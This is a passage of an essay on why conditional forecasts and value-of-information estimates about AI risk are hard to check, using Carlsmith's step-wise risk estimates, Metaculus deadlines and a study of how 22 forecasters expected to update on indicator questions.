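Nobody can check a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. Carlsmith's figures imply only a 14% chance that the first four steps would all happen by 2070, so his 40% for the fifth step will most likely never be tested. The problem is worse for policies, because a government either adopts one or doesn't, and the forecast for the other choice is never checked. Someone who dislikes a policy can therefore exaggerate its dangers, and if the government believes the forecast and drops the policy, no one will find out that the forecast was wrong.

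Even if the condition does come true, the wait for the outcome can be very long. The questions on Metaculus close in July 2100.

Another problem with value of information is that it relies on people to predict their own reactions. When the evidence arrives, they may be more stubborn than they expected, or decide that it isn't quite what they had meant. They may also respond to one another's views. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both groups, one of the most informative indicators was whether their peers would change their minds. And people may be moved by evidence they had not listed, like the growing public attention to AI that led some concerned participants to lower their estimates during the project. The concerned group's median fell by about four times as much as they could expect the best indicator to narrow the gap between the groups by 2030.

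Most of the collaboration's indicator questions will have answers in 2030. Researchers could then ask the same 22 people for new estimates and compare them with the ones they said they would give.
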